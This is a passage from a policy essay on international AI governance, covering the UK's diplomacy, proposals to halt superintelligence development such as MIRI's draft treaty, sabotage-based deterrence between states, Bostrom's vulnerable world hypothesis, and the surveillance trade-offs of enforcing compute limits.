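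Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the effort but warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. That seems the wrong order. Britain doesn't need other countries' agreement to require incident reports from companies that operate there, and it would be more persuasive in Manchester if it already did.

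### Halt, limit or leave alone

Some people want much more than a compact. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it within days, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The next month, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty for such a halt. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require owners to move any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better training methods.

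This would intrude severely on ordinary science. Supporters of the ban answer that slowing research for a few decades is worth it if superintelligence could kill everyone. That follows if the danger is as large as they think and the ban would hold. People who doubt either point can reasonably prefer limits that cover only the largest developers.

Others doubt that any treaty is possible while states have so much to gain from leading in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one country came close to a decisive lead, its rivals could hack its training runs or, in the worst case, attack its data centers. Such deterrence requires no treaty, but states would still need much of the information a treaty would require. A government that misjudged how close its rival was to a decisive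 lead might start a war over a harmless data center, and inspections would make that mistake less likely.

The skeptics are right that neither government has shown it wants a treaty. Their argument that rivals can't make one is less convincing, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated several while aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

The deepest disagreement is over whether anyone should have enough power to enforce a halt worldwide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for such a power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Suppose anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from sand in a kitchen. Among billions of people, a few would want to use it,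 and arresting them afterwards wouldn't help. Bostrom concluded that if such a technology exists to be discovered, civilization can survive it only with very effective policing in every country, strong global governance, or both, depending on the technology. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones.

Bostrom didn't claim that the urn contains a black ball, and he discussed the risk that such surveillance would serve a tyrant. Critics think tyranny may be a greater risk than the one the surveillance guards against. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than past tyrannies, because it would have no foreign rivals to outcompete it or shelter its dissidents. He guessed a 5% chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Jeremy Howard's fear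 of concentrated power applies here too. If inspectors could shut down every large AI system except their own government's, that government would have the unmatched power the treaty was supposed to prevent.

An AI treaty could start with far less surveillance than the freedom tag. Inspectors who visit a few hundred large data centers would learn nothing about most people's lives. But they might have to watch more and more people as training required less compute. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ in ten years, which one H100 could do in less than a day. The trend may not last that long, and MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow it. But enforcing those restrictions would mean policing what scientists study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

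A treaty could guard against this by limiting inspectors to large data centers and expiring after, say, five years unless members renewed it. Governments would then have to argue publicly for any wider surveillance. The time limit would also fit Bostrom's more recent views. In a 2026 paper, he weighed the danger of superintelligence against the deaths of people waiting for cures it might bring. Under many assumptions, he found it best to move quickly toward the technology and pause only briefly before fully deploying it. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.
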